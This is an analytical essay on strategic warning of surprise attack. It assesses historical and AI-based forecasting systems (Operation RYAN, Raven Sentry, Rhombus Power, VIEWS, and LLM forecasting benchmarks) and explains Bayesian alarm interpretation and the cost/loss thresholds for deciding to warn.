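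Many historians have since described the exercise as a near miss, but Miles (2020) calls this a myth in *The War Scare That Wasn't*. Using archives from several former Warsaw Pact countries, Miles argues that Soviet leaders never believed the exercise concealed an attack and never considered striking first. Miles also argues that Operation RYAN could not have pushed them towards war because it was "nowhere near operational" at the time.

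The National Security Archive had already argued that the danger should be taken seriously. It published a Soviet military journal article on how hard it had been to distinguish NATO's 1983 exercises from preparations for a large attack. In an interview it also published, Viktor Yesin, a general who had served in the Soviet missile forces, recalled that his unit went on combat alert. But the Archive conceded that there was no evidence of an "imminent" Soviet launch.

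In 1981 Andropov told the head of the Stasi that the United States was "preparing for war, but it is not willing to start a war", then added that he might be wrong. Both sides cite this remark, which the National Security Archive treats as ominous and Miles treats as evidence that Andropov thought the Americans understood the risks.

Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, finds Miles persuasive. He explains that the opposing view, that the exercise nearly led to war, became so popular because Gordievsky had said so and the Board's review, released in 2015, seemed to confirm it. Torigian warns against using American intelligence documents to establish what people in Moscow believed, and asks whether a different incident might have been more dangerous, given how tense relations already were.

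The evidence for a near-launch is weak, as even the National Security Archive's concession suggests. But the services' own files are strong evidence that Operation RYAN was unfinished. The KGB did not create a division to assess the reports until July 1984, and had filled 50 of its 300 posts at that point. Stations in the West had been sending reports since at least early 1983, so alarming material was reaching Moscow before the KGB had a proper system for checking it. If Miles is right, the system did little harm in 1983 because nobody important relied on it, but that would not make its warnings more accurate.

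American analysts made the opposite mistake, in the Board's view. In May and August 1984 they told the president that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of war, and they dismissed Soviet statements about it as propaganda. The Board thought the evidence did not support such confidence. When parts of the Soviet forces went on unusual alert during Able Archer, the officers in charge of the exercise did nothing, and the Board credited them with lowering the risk. However, they had acted on instinct, without guidance on what the alert might mean.

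### Raven Sentry and attacks in Afghanistan

The American military had a much easier forecasting problem in Afghanistan. As US and allied troops left in 2019 and 2020, they lost informants, surveillance aircraft and analysts, while insurgents kept attacking the government's district and provincial centres. *Raven Sentry* (Spahr, 2024) describes the program that intelligence officers and commercial engineers built to warn of these attacks. Spahr, an army colonel, took part in the project as chief of staff of the coalition's intelligence directorate in Kabul.

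The team had many past attacks to study, and its members had served repeated tours during 18 years of war. Insurgents had sometimes attacked the same place at the same time of year with the same kinds of weapons as their predecessors had during the Soviet occupation in the 1980s. Attacks were also more likely when the temperature was above 40 degrees Fahrenheit (about 4 degrees Celsius), the moon was less than 30 per cent lit and there was no rain. The program used these conditions to adjust its estimate of risk but did not count them as signs of a particular attack.

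To find more direct signs, the analysts identified past attacks from press reports, then went back through several weeks of commercial satellite images and social media posts to see what had happened at nearby mosques, meeting places and infiltration routes. Afghan colleagues pointed out signs the Americans had missed. For example, civilians who expected an attack might close their markets early or stay away from the mosque. The engineers trained the program on three databases of past attacks and connected it to 17 commercial sources of geographic data, along with news reports and other public information. The risk in an area usually rose above the warning threshold only when there were several anomalies, often combined with favourable weather or other background conditions.

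The team used no classified material, so engineers without security clearances could work on the program and the coalition could share its warnings with the Afghans. Satellite images proved more useful than social media, which were inconsistent and imprecise. Analysts labelled many of the early events by hand in spreadsheets, and they had to adapt the program whenever a source changed its format.

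In October 2020 the analysts judged that Raven Sentry was about 70 per cent accurate and began running it full-time. In weekly reports, they named the centres at higher risk and the period of danger. In one, they warned of a likely attack on the provincial centre in Jalalabad between 1 and 12 July. In testing, the program had responded to more than 41 attacks in five violent provinces, usually with more notice than the 48 hours the team wanted.

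These results are encouraging but hard to interpret, because Spahr does not explain what "70 per cent accurate" means. Suppose insurgents attack 10 of 100 centres in a fortnight. If a program warned of seven of those attacks, its builders could call it 70 per cent accurate whether it had issued ten warnings or fifty. By another common measure, a program that never issued a warning would be 90 per cent accurate. The 41 attacks show that the program could detect real ones, but Spahr does not say how many false alarms it raised. There were probably a fair number, since the team tuned the program to accept some false alarms in order to miss fewer attacks, as doctors do with cancer screening tests. Predicting an attack within a twelve-day window is also easier than predicting the exact day.

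The team used the program in a way that limited the harm from false alarms. Analysts treated each warning as a raw report and a reason to look more closely at an area. They reviewed the results before distributing them and compared them with other intelligence, such as classified images and intercepted signals. Because the early predictions were sometimes wrong and hard to understand, the team taught new analysts about the program's weaknesses so they would not trust it blindly. The developers also worked shifts on the operations floor, where they got to know the people who would act on their reports. Spahr concluded that Raven Sentry made analysts more efficient but could not replace them.

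The experiment ended in August 2021, when the Taliban took Kabul. The program's designers had built it to warn of attacks on particular government centres, so the fall of Kabul was not a failure by that standard. A count of past attacks on those centres could not establish whether the Afghan government would survive.

### Did an AI system predict the invasion of Ukraine?

Rhombus Power, a Silicon Valley company, claims a much bigger success. Bajak (2024), in *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT*, reports that the company used generative AI to predict Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine "with 80% certainty four ..." for an unnamed US government client. The company's system draws on more than 5,000 streams of public data in 250 languages, including news and satellite images.

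The company's founder, Anshu Roy, had described the work a year earlier in The National's *Did AI predict the Wagner rebellion?* (2023). He recalled that in late 2021 the system, called Guardian, detected unusual activity at certain important locations, then identified key people there and examined what they were buying. These findings suggested preparations for "the long haul" once someone had interpreted them in context. The account is plausible, but Roy gave no probability or date for an invasion. Preparations for a long stay could also have been consistent with a prolonged threat meant to extract concessions from Ukraine.

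Some evidence suggests that Rhombus can build a useful warning system. Gradient Consulting's *The Economist*, a note by a consultant to Rhombus, states that the company built Raven Sentry. But the consultant has an interest in the company's reputation, and Spahr does not name the contractor. Even if Rhombus did build Raven Sentry, success with frequent insurgent attacks would be only weak evidence that the company could predict one ruler's decision. Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025), in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, cite Rhombus as an example of what AI could offer, but they call its predictions "reportedly accurate" and rely on Bajak's article for them. They also conclude that no AI system can yet predict geopolitical flashpoints consistently and with high accuracy.

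To credit the claim, an outsider would need to see the forecast itself, with a date the client could confirm. The forecast would have to define an invasion and give a deadline for it. "Russia will use force against Ukraine" would be a much safer prediction than "Russia will try to take Kyiv by the end of February", especially since Russia had been using force there since 2014.

The company would also have to release its other forecasts, because a single success cannot show whether 80 per cent was the right figure. Eight in ten events forecast at 80 per cent should happen, and checking that requires many forecasts. A system that gave 80 per cent to every large build-up would have been right about this one too.

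Russia's earlier build-up, in the spring of 2021, would be a particularly good test of Guardian. The Taipei Times (2026) reports that American intelligence had learned President Vladimir Putin might use a speech on 21 April to make the case for military action. President Joe Biden was alarmed enough to telephone Putin and propose a summit. The speech was milder than expected, and the next day the Russian army announced that its exercises at the border were over. Guardian's later forecast would look less impressive if it also gave a high probability of invasion that April, but the claim would be much stronger if its estimate was low in April and rose sharply in October.

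The forecast's value also depends on what people knew at the time. Four months before the invasion was late October 2021, about a month before the American and British warnings, by Copple's dating. That lead would be useful if the system had found the evidence itself. But its sources included world news, so it might have been picking up the concerns of officials and journalists. The company could check this by rerunning the system without news reports to see whether the probability still rose. Until it publishes such evidence, the claim remains one success reported by the company that sells the product.

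### Past cases, time and feedback

The three systems differ in how much their builders could learn from experience:

| System | Past cases of the event | Time horizon | Feedback on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| VRYAN and Operation RYAN | None | No fixed date for the model; seven to ten days assumed for preparations | Almost none; Moscow praised alarming reports |
| Raven Sentry | Many; more than 41 in testing alone | About two days to two weeks | Frequent; analysts could soon see whether an attack had followed |
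| Rhombus Power's Ukraine forecast | Few comparable invasions | Four months | One known success; no public record of misses |

The KGB's model was the largest, with 40,000 weights, but its specialists had no past cases to base them on. They could have chosen very different weights, and no result would have shown which were better. Raven Sentry was far less ambitious but still useful. Its builders had a narrow question, years of examples and a new set of outcomes every few weeks, which they used to correct the program.

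The time horizon also affects the feedback. When Raven Sentry warned of an attack by 12 July, the analysts knew on 13 July whether it had come. The KGB's officers never reached a date that would show whether they were right. Each month without an American attack could mean that their fears were wrong or that the attack was still to come. A model can stay in use indefinitely under those conditions, and Operation RYAN lasted eight years.

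Newer AI does not remove this difficulty. Balakrishnan and colleagues name the scarcity of past cases and the decisions of individuals as the two main obstacles to predicting geopolitical events. More computing power can extract more information from satellite images, but it cannot supply more past cases comparable to the invasion of Ukraine.

A warning service could get more feedback by using its program to forecast smaller, earlier events. In the border example, the program might estimate whether the neighbour will move ammunition forward by Friday, call up its railway reservists this month or send the four divisions home on the announced date. The service could then check dozens of results before it had to decide whether to trust the program about a war, although good results would still be only indirect evidence about what the neighbour's rulers will decide.

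## Forecasting wars with statistical and language models

The KGB's officers could not tell whether their forecasts were accurate. Researchers outside government avoid this problem by forecasting violence in many countries every month and checking each forecast against what happens. Their older models are statistical and are trained on records of past violence. The newer ones are language models that use news reports to answer questions about what will happen next.

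### Three kinds of forecast

In April 2025 Balakrishnan and colleagues surveyed these models in a joint report by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at Britain's Alan Turing Institute. They interviewed officials, academics and companies, mostly in the autumn of 2024, and sorted the models by what they predict.

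Instability scores have the longest forecasting range. A model uses a large amount of data about a country to produce one number for its risk of political violence, and some developers claim to do this two years in advance. The scores help an intelligence service decide where to look, but they often repeat what its analysts already know. According to the report, most policymakers would say they did not need a model to know that Denmark is stable and Niger is unstable.

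Other models predict the result of an event that everyone knows is coming, such as an election. They combine polls with economic data, and past elections provide many examples with known results. These models forecast months ahead at most, and often only weeks, because the data they depend on keep changing.

The most precise models predict where something will happen, using satellite images, news and social media to estimate where troops are and where they might go next. They forecast days to weeks ahead, and developers usually focus them on a small area, such as the Taiwan Strait. Raven Sentry's forecasts for Afghan government centres are an example.

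A strategic warning must identify a particular event and do so long in advance, but these models provide one without the other. In the border example, an instability score could have marked the frontier as dangerous years ago, and a location model might show which road the four divisions will take next week. The election type does not apply because a war has no scheduled date.

### How VIEWS forecasts deaths in war

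One of the best-known public systems is VIEWS, the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System, which the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) runs with Uppsala University. It uses open data on past violence, social and economic conditions, climate, geography and political institutions. Machine-learning programs look for combinations of these conditions that went with many or few deaths in the past, then apply those patterns to the latest data.

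The system estimates how many people will die in fighting that involves at least one government. Every month, the team publishes new estimates for each month up to three years ahead. According to Uppsala University, the estimates cover whole countries worldwide and, in Africa and the Middle East, squares measuring half a degree on each side, or about 55 kilometres at the equator.

For 2026 the model's central estimate was 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine, 7,700 in Israel and Palestine, and 4,300 in Sudan. Burkina Faso ranked tenth, with 1,200. The estimate for Ukraine was less than half of the 59,600 deaths already recorded there in 2025, partly because the model allows for the possibility that the war will end. PRIO adds that the forecasts tend to be conservative.

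PRIO reports that the system correctly identified six of the ten deadliest countries in 2023 and seven in 2024. That is a respectable result, but several of the deadliest wars in any year began in earlier years. Judging the system's skill also requires knowing how many of the ten a forecaster would have found by copying the previous year's list.

Iran was not among the ten countries for 2026. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked it, Iran struck back the same day, and within a week the fighting had drawn in nine countries. The omission does not prove the model was wrong, because a central estimate averages over everything that might happen. A 1 per cent chance of a war that kills 100,000 people adds only 1,000 to a country's expected deaths, which is less than the figure for Burkina Faso. A list of expected deaths is therefore a poor guide to unlikely disasters, which are often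 what a warning service most needs to know about.

In *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*, Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) invited other researchers to assign probabilities to a range of possible death tolls instead of forecasting a single number. PRIO explains that policymakers could act earlier if they knew that a forecast average of ten deaths next month included a small chance of 1,000. Thirteen institutions took part, and the organisers scored the forecasts against the real figures as they came in from July 2024 to June 2025.

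In February 2025 a benchmark called Conflictology was in the lead, both for countries and for smaller areas. It is a very simple model that treats the recent record of deaths in a place as the range of what may happen there next. The organisers had included it as a standard for the others to beat, and none of the more elaborate models had yet done so.

### Why a new war is harder to predict

A simple benchmark can do so well because most of the world's violence continues from one month to the next. Suppose that 20 of 200 countries are at war, and that over the next year three of those wars end and three of the 180 peaceful countries go to war. A forecaster who repeats last year's list will be right about 194 of the 200 countries, or 97 per cent, but will miss every new war.

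A second forecaster also expects all 20 wars to continue, but warns of war in ten of the peaceful countries and correctly predicts two of the three new wars. Because of its eight false alarms, it is right about only 188 countries, or 94 per cent. A government that fears surprise would still much prefer the second forecaster, though the first is right more often.

Two recent studies show how strongly past violence shapes both the forecasts and the scores. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) compares VIEWS with a rival method, ShapeFinder, along the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023. The VIEWS forecast looked like a blurred copy of the previous year's deaths. It predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 squares, but only seven squares had that many. ShapeFinder predicted eight such squares. This is a single region, chosen to illustrate ShapeFinder's advantages, but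 one would expect such blurring from a model that relies heavily on recent history.

The other study, *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), used VIEWS as its benchmark for the year from August 2024 to July 2025. That year, 77 countries, or 40 per cent, had at least one death from conflict. Ukraine had 57,166 deaths, more than three times as many as Israel and Palestine, which came next. When a few known wars account for so many of the deaths, a model can score well by estimating their death tolls correctly, even if it is poor at predicting where the next war will start.

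Forecasters also have better evidence about a war in progress, because last month's deaths are a good guide to next month's. Before a new war, the death count may be zero until the attack, so a model has to rely on conditions such as poverty or weak institutions, which change slowly and are present in many countries that stay at peace.

### How to score a probability

A forecaster who gives a 30 per cent chance of war is neither right nor wrong when war breaks out. Researchers therefore score probabilities with the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. For a forecast of 80 per cent, the two possible scores are:

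- If the event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- If it does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

The score for a set of questions is the average, and lower is better. Someone who answers 50 per cent every time gets 0.25.

A good average score can hide failure on rare events. Suppose forecasters answer 100 questions about whether a particular country will be attacked in a particular month, and only one attack happens. A forecaster who answers zero every time scores 0.01. Another, who answers 30 per cent for the attack that happens and 1 per cent for the other 99, scores 0.005. Both scores look excellent, but only the second forecaster gave any hint of the attack. In a larger set that also covered elections and share prices, the difference between their scores would almost vanish.

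### How a language model makes a forecast

A language model can answer a question about the future directly, but developers get better forecasts by building a research process around it. Suppose a service in the border example asks whether the neighbour's troops will cross the frontier before 1 November.

The system first gathers evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes how a leading system from the company Cassi AI breaks a question into smaller ones, writes search queries for them and keeps the relevant, recent results. Here the smaller questions might be how earlier September exercises ended and whether the railways have changed their timetables. In one live test covered by *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's analyses and other research, removing the search made the Brier score 3.6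 times worse.

Next, the model reasons about what it has found. Metaculus, a forecasting website that runs its own bots for comparison, tells them to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario that would lead to each answer. It also reminds them that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, "since the world changes slowly most of the time". This is sound advice for most questions, but the same assumption leaves governments exposed to surprise, because an attack on a country at peace ends the status quo.

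The system then repeats the process, often with several different models, and combines the answers. Suppose that five runs give 4, 5, 6, 9 and 30 per cent. Taking the median gives 6 per cent, which protects the forecast from one bad run. But if the fifth run gave 30 per cent because it alone had found a report of the requisitioned wagons, the median discards the most useful result. Cassi's system uses another language model to read the reasoning behind the forecasts before producing a final number, so the report could still affect the result.

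Finally, some developers correct a system's forecasts using its record. If events that it put at 10 per cent have happened 15 per cent of the time, they raise its later forecasts of 10 per cent accordingly. *AI forecasting in 2026* found that such a correction improved the bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016.

Such forecasts are fast and cheap. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes asking a commercial system how likely it was that the rate of colds in America would halve by 2040. The system answered 7 per cent, citing 212 sources, in five minutes and at a cost of eight dollars. A rival system gave 8.8 per cent, and an expert human forecaster gave 5 to 10 per cent. Their agreement does not show that any of them was right, but the low price matters for warning. An intelligence service could ask 200 questions a day for $1,600,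 including questions about countries that none of its analysts has time to follow.

### Language models against expert forecasters

The usual human standard is the superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute compares superforecasters with AI systems on ForecastBench, a test that uses only questions whose answers nobody yet knows. According to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, superforecasters were clearly ahead in October 2025, with a Brier score of 0.081 to the best language model's 0.101. At about the rate the models were then improving, they would close that gap in a little over a year.

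By July 2026 the institute could no longer statistically distinguish systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind from the superforecasters. The AI systems had caught up first on ForecastBench's "dataset" questions, which a program generates from regularly updated figures such as share prices. The other type, "market" questions, come from forecasting sites and more often concern single events. Cassi's system was the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

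Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the institute was comparing improving machines with a "frozen human baseline". The superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, on different questions, and the institute adjusted statistically for difficulty. The institute lists this weakness among its caveats. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* also reports complaints that many of the questions concern weather, sport and finance, where access to data matters more than judgement, and that with so many AI entries, one will eventually beat the human score by luck.

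For the market questions, forecasters also receive the current market price. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August had done worse than that price, and that none had demonstrably beaten it. A system could therefore score well by staying close to the price, which reflects what other people already thought.

Metaculus's tournaments avoid the objection about old human forecasts, because professional forecasters and bots answer the same questions in the same season, and the bots cannot see the professionals' answers. In the spring of 2026, a team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best bots answered 99 questions. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports an average score of −1.25 for the bots, compared with −20.03 a year earlier, where zero would mean that the teams did equally well. The bots were weaker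 on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions and stronger on numerical ones, although there were too few questions for much confidence in this.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports a score of −0.26, a difference well within the range of chance. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

Bots and people also compete openly in the Metaculus Cup, which has about fifty questions a season. An AI system came third in the spring. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 22 August AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer contest, including first. De Neufville works with one of the competing companies, but a year earlier he had written that language models could not match the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now thinks that much of what people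 call judgement is a substitute for analysis that would take them too long, and that an AI system can do that analysis. For one question, an AI system read Ethiopian election results from official documents in Amharic.

These results show that the best AI systems forecast about as well as expert humans on public questions with answers due in weeks or months. The Metaculus contests are the stronger evidence because people and bots answered the same questions at the same time.

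### How many of the questions resemble a hidden attack?

Very few questions on forecasting benchmarks are about surprise attack. Metaculus drew its spring questions from 17 categories, including geopolitics and nuclear risks but also sport, space and cryptocurrencies. It lists as typical questions how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by 15 March. ForecastBench takes its dataset questions from five sources, one of which is ACLED, a database of political violence. Questions based on a running count of violent events mainly test how well a forecaster can follow a conflict that has already begun.

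The Metaculus Cup came closer with the question "Will the US attack Iran?" But someone had to think of that attack before anyone could forecast it, and in a fundamental surprise nobody does. Forecasters in these contests also work from public information that mostly hasn't been arranged to mislead them, whereas an attacker may be working hard to mislead intelligence analysts.

Adding a few more questions about attacks would not settle the matter quickly. Suppose each season included two questions about possible surprise attacks, and one in twenty of those attacks took place. Researchers would see about one attack every ten seasons, far too few to tell whether a forecaster who predicted it was skilled or lucky.

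Past wars are hard to use as extra test cases. A language model trained on text from 2023 already has information about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and instructing it to ignore that information does not work. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment in which models instructed to act as if they did not know an outcome had Brier scores that differed by 52 per cent from those of models without that knowledge.

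*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* avoided this problem by testing models on the war with Iran, which began after their training had ended. The researchers chose 11 moments between 27 February, the eve of the first strikes, and 6 March, and across them asked 42 questions that could be checked against later events. At several early moments, some models predicted an escalation before the fighting started. Their forecasts were at first that the war would be contained quickly, but shifted towards a longer conflict as news came in.

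This test is the closest of these to a real warning problem, and it is encouraging that some models flagged danger. But the researchers picked the 11 moments because something important happened at each. They included no tense week after which nothing happened, so the study cannot show how often the models would have raised a false alarm. They also did not intend the study to measure forecasting accuracy.

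### Scarce data and the decisions of leaders

Balakrishnan and colleagues gave scarce data as one of two main reasons why no AI system could predict geopolitical flashpoints reliably. They compared the problem with weather forecasting. Meteorologists have records of many storms, and even a cyclone is an extreme version of an ordinary storm, whereas wars are rarer and differ more from one another. Most datasets hold a few dozen cases, or hundreds at best, when developers would ideally have tens of thousands. Researchers have also recorded little about what keeps a country at peace, so a model has few cases in which the danger signs appeared and war did not follow. The report recommends a three-phase programme whose first aim is better data.

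The other reason is that wars may depend on the decisions of individuals. A leader can act on impulse, seize an opportunity or change course after an argument with an adviser, and even good secret intelligence may not reveal what that leader is thinking. The person who matters may also be someone no intelligence service would have been watching. The report gives the example of the fruit seller whose self-immolation set off the Arab Spring. It concludes that a model can "track the tinder and the kindling" but not predict when someone will strike the match. It therefore recommends also using AI after a shock to work out quickly what might follow, especially in places to which intelligence services pay little attention.

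Language models have made the small number of past wars less of an obstacle to forecasting. A statistical model needs many past cases recorded in the same format, while a language model can draw on histories, speeches and news reports in many languages, and can compare a new crisis with old ones that nobody has entered in a database.

The second obstacle remains, because a system could not discover a decision that a foreign ruler had not yet made. A system given everything he ever said could only estimate how he tends to behave under pressure, though perhaps better than an analyst could.

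The report is therefore outdated evidence that AI forecasts world events worse than experts do. When its researchers were conducting their interviews in late 2024, Metaculus's professionals were beating the bots by about ten points, and the gap has since almost closed. But the report's narrower finding, that no system reliably predicts flashpoints, still stands. None of the 2026 results shows a system that does, and matching human experts would not make a system reliable, because experts have often failed to foresee wars.

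A bot that forecasts at least as well as the analysts and costs less may be enough for an intelligence service deciding how to use its staff. The 2026 contests make it plausible that bots can do this for short-term questions on which the evidence is public. The contests are weaker evidence about analysts who read secret intelligence every day, since neither the people nor the bots in them had any.

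Forecasters disagree about how much further AI forecasting can improve. Astral Codex Ten quotes the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predicting that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because much of the remaining error comes from chance in the events themselves. The blog's author found no decisive argument against this and expected to have a good idea of the answer within a year. If AI scores level off near those of the best human forecasters, that would support the prediction. If they keep rising, some of the uncertainty that analysts attribute to foreign leaders came from limits on how much the analysts could read.

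## From a probability of attack to a decision to warn

A government told that the chance of attack next week is 4 per cent must decide whether to call up reserves it will probably not need or do nothing and risk losing a war. Bayes' rule gives the chance of attack after an alarm, and comparing the cost of an alert with the damage an attack would do shows whether that chance is high enough to act on. A program can do both calculations instantly, but it needs figures for that cost and damage, and for how often attacks happen.

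### What an alarm means when attacks are rare

Suppose the neighbour in the border example attacks in one week in 1,000, or about once in 19 years. A model raises the alarm in 90 per cent of weeks with an attack and in 2 per cent of quiet weeks. Over 100,000 weeks there would be 100 attacks, and the model would detect 90 of them. In the 99,900 quiet weeks it would raise 1,998 false alarms, about one a year. An attack would therefore follow 90 of the 2,088 alarms, or 4.3 per cent.

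Bayes' rule gives the same answer in one line:

P(attack, given an alarm) = P(alarm, given an attack) × P(attack) ÷ P(alarm) = 0.9 × 0.001 ÷ 0.02088 = 0.043

The figure 0.02088 is the chance of an alarm in any week, true or false. The border example earlier used the odds form of the rule. An alarm is 45 times as likely in a week with an attack as in a quiet one (0.9 ÷ 0.02), so it turns 1-to-999 odds of an attack into 45-to-999 odds. The alarm is strong evidence, but an attack was so unlikely beforehand that a quiet week is still much more likely.

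If the model caught every attack but raised as many false alarms, the chance that an alarm means war would rise only to 4.8 per cent. Cutting false alarms to 0.2 per cent of quiet weeks instead would raise it to 31 per cent. To reach an even chance, the model could raise a false alarm only about once in 21 years.

The base rate matters just as much, and people can reasonably disagree about it. One analyst might count all weeks since the last war and put the rate of attack at one in 1,000. Another might count only weeks in which an army stood ready at a frontier, and put it at one in 20. With the second base rate, the same alarm means a 70 per cent chance of war. Applying the rule cannot by itself determine which set of weeks is the right comparison.

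### The CIA's trials of Bayes' rule

The CIA tried dividing this work between analysts and a computer about fifty years ago. Zlotnick's 1972 article *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* describes trials in which analysts estimated the odds of war only once, at the start. For each new report, they judged only how much more likely the report would be if war were imminent than if it were not. The computer multiplied the odds by that ratio and stored the result.

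Zlotnick saw two advantages. Analysts no longer had to defend earlier conclusions, because nobody asked them for any. Psychologists had also found signs that people are better at judging one piece of evidence than at combining many.

The agency's Office of Political Research later used the method in regular reports, including a series on the risk of an Arab-Israeli war between 1974 and 1976. Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* gives an example. An analyst puts the chance that Israel is planning to attack Syria within 30 days at 10 per cent. Israel's finance minister then says that the economy is one of war and scarcity. The analyst thinks the minister would be 99 per cent likely to say this if Israel were planning an attack and 80 per cent likely if it were not, so the estimate rises to 12 per cent. One such remark barely changes the estimate, but the method combines many of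 them, whereas an analyst might forget some or give too much weight to the latest.

None of the wars in question broke out while the office was watching for them, so Schweitzer could report only that the method had predicted "non-events". The method moved towards a firm forecast of peace sooner than the analysts' intuition did. That is weak evidence in its favour, since a method biased towards peace would also have done well in those months. Schweitzer also caught a few analysts choosing their numbers to get the total they wanted.

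Some evidence is hard to use with Bayes' rule. In 1962 President Kennedy publicly warned the Soviet Union against putting missiles in Cuba. Zlotnick notes that someone applying the rule mechanically would treat the warnings as evidence that missiles were coming, since Kennedy was more likely to issue them if they were. But Kennedy meant the warnings to stop the shipments, and they might have done so. Evidence also goes out of date, because a government that honestly promises restraint in July can change its mind by September.

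A language model could now suggest a ratio for every report, which would remove most of the labour. But it could also repeat one mistaken ratio thousands of times, so an intelligence service would still need to check the ratios the model assigned to each type of report.

### When a probability is high enough

Let C be the cost of an alert and L the loss that the alert would avert if the attack came. The government pays C whether or not the attack comes. If it does not issue the alert, it loses L with probability p, which is an average loss of p × L. It should therefore warn when p × L is greater than C, or, dividing both sides by L, when:

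p > C ÷ L

The ratio of cost to loss is the warning threshold. A government facing a 4.3 per cent chance of attack should warn if the loss is 100 times the cost, because the threshold is then 1 per cent. It should wait if the loss is only 10 times the cost, which raises the threshold to 10 per cent. Warning and waiting are equally good when the loss is about 23 times the cost.

A service that follows this rule correctly may be wrong most of the time. With a 1 per cent threshold, it should act on every alarm from the model above, even though about 22 in every 23 are false. *Strategic Warning* (Davis 2003), a paper for the CIA's school of analysis, therefore argues that the aim of warning is to "maximize damage limitation not predictive accuracy".

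In *No Man in the Machine*, the Israeli defence columnist Oren (2021) compares the risk of attack with the chance of rain. If the chance of rain is 30 per cent, most people should take an umbrella, because carrying one is little trouble. But Oren adds that a mass call-up of reserves is neither cheap nor always useful.

Governments also have cheaper measures than a full call-up, each with its own threshold. The table gives invented figures for the border example, on a scale where an unexpected attack would cost 100:

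| Measure | Cost | Loss averted if attacked | Threshold | At a 4.3 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel leave | 0.02 | 5 | 0.4 per cent | Act |
| Recall railway reservists | 0.5 | 25 | 2 per cent | Act |
| Mobilise fully | 8 | 80 | 10 per cent | Wait |

This is the strongest reason to accept Copple's advice to plan on ambiguous warning. A commander who waits for certainty sets a threshold close to 100 per cent, which makes sense only if preparing for an attack is nearly as bad as suffering one. Copple finds that many officials in Washington below the most senior officers still assume that unambiguous warning will always come in time for the final preparations. American agencies rate their confidence in a judgement as high, moderate or low, and Copple equates unambiguous warning with high confidence. A plan that starts only at high confidence makes no use of a moderate-confidence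 warning, which may be the only kind the government gets.

The officers who want certainty have a better case when the planned response is hard to reverse. If the neighbour was only holding an exercise, a pre-emptive strike would start the war it was meant to prevent, while cancelling leave carries no such danger. A mistaken strike would do almost as much harm as being attacked, so the probability of attack needed to justify one should be very high.

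### Lead time and the temptation to wait

The loss that an alert averts depends on how much time is left. In the table, full mobilisation averts a loss of 80 if the reserves have a week to reach the frontier. If they have only two days, it might avert 20, and the threshold would rise from 10 to 40 per cent. The analysts in the border example, who reached 32 per cent after they saw the field hospitals, should therefore recommend mobilising if a week is left, but the cheaper measures if only two days are left.

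Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the evidence is likely to improve faster than the chance to use it disappears. Grabo argues in *Strategic Warning* (1972) that the evidence does not usually improve that fast. The most visible preparations are the large movements of troops and supplies, which an army often makes weeks or months ahead. The last steps, such as staff conferences and the final orders, are easy to hide, and preparations may even seem to pause.

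Zlotnick adds a reason based on Bayes' rule. Early in a crisis, troops moving to the border may be strong evidence of an invasion. After weeks of threats and military alerts, though, the only believable alternative to invasion is extreme pressure that stops just short of it. A government applying such pressure would also send troops to the border, so their movement barely changes the odds, as with the tanks in the border example.

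The date of an attack is even harder to predict. Grabo cites a study of 162 planned attacks, of which about 44 per cent were late and 5 per cent early, mostly because of weather or administrative problems. Even a spy who had read the enemy's plan would have given the wrong date almost half the time. In 1945 Japanese intelligence watched Soviet forces build up in the Far East for seven months and correctly concluded that they could attack at any time after 1 August. The army in Manchuria still had no immediate warning when the attack came on the night of 8 August. An estimate of the chance of attack over the next month is less specific than a predicted day, but it fits the evidence better.

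### The price of crying wolf

The rule so far treats each alarm as if it were the last. A false alarm can also make people less likely to act on the next one. Call this damage F. Since it arises only when no attack comes, the service should warn when p × L is greater than C + (1 − p) × F, which gives a new threshold:

p > (C + F) ÷ (L + F)

If the alert costs 1, the averted loss is 100 and the damage to later warnings is 4, the threshold for warning rises from 1 per cent to 4.8 per cent, so the 4.3 per cent probability of attack after the alarm no longer justifies a warning.

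The size of F in practice is uncertain. Hitler reportedly postponed his attack in the west 29 times before May 1940. Colonel Hans Oster of German counter-intelligence told the Dutch of nearly all the postponements, then gave them a week's notice of the real date. The Dutch still did not alert their forces. The Belgians, who had also received many warnings, did alert theirs, according to Grabo. The same series of false alarms thus affected two neighbouring governments differently. Before the Korean War, about one report a month gave a date for a North Korean attack, and American intelligence attached no more weight to the report for June 1950 than to the others. Grabo suspects that the communist services planted some or all of these reports.

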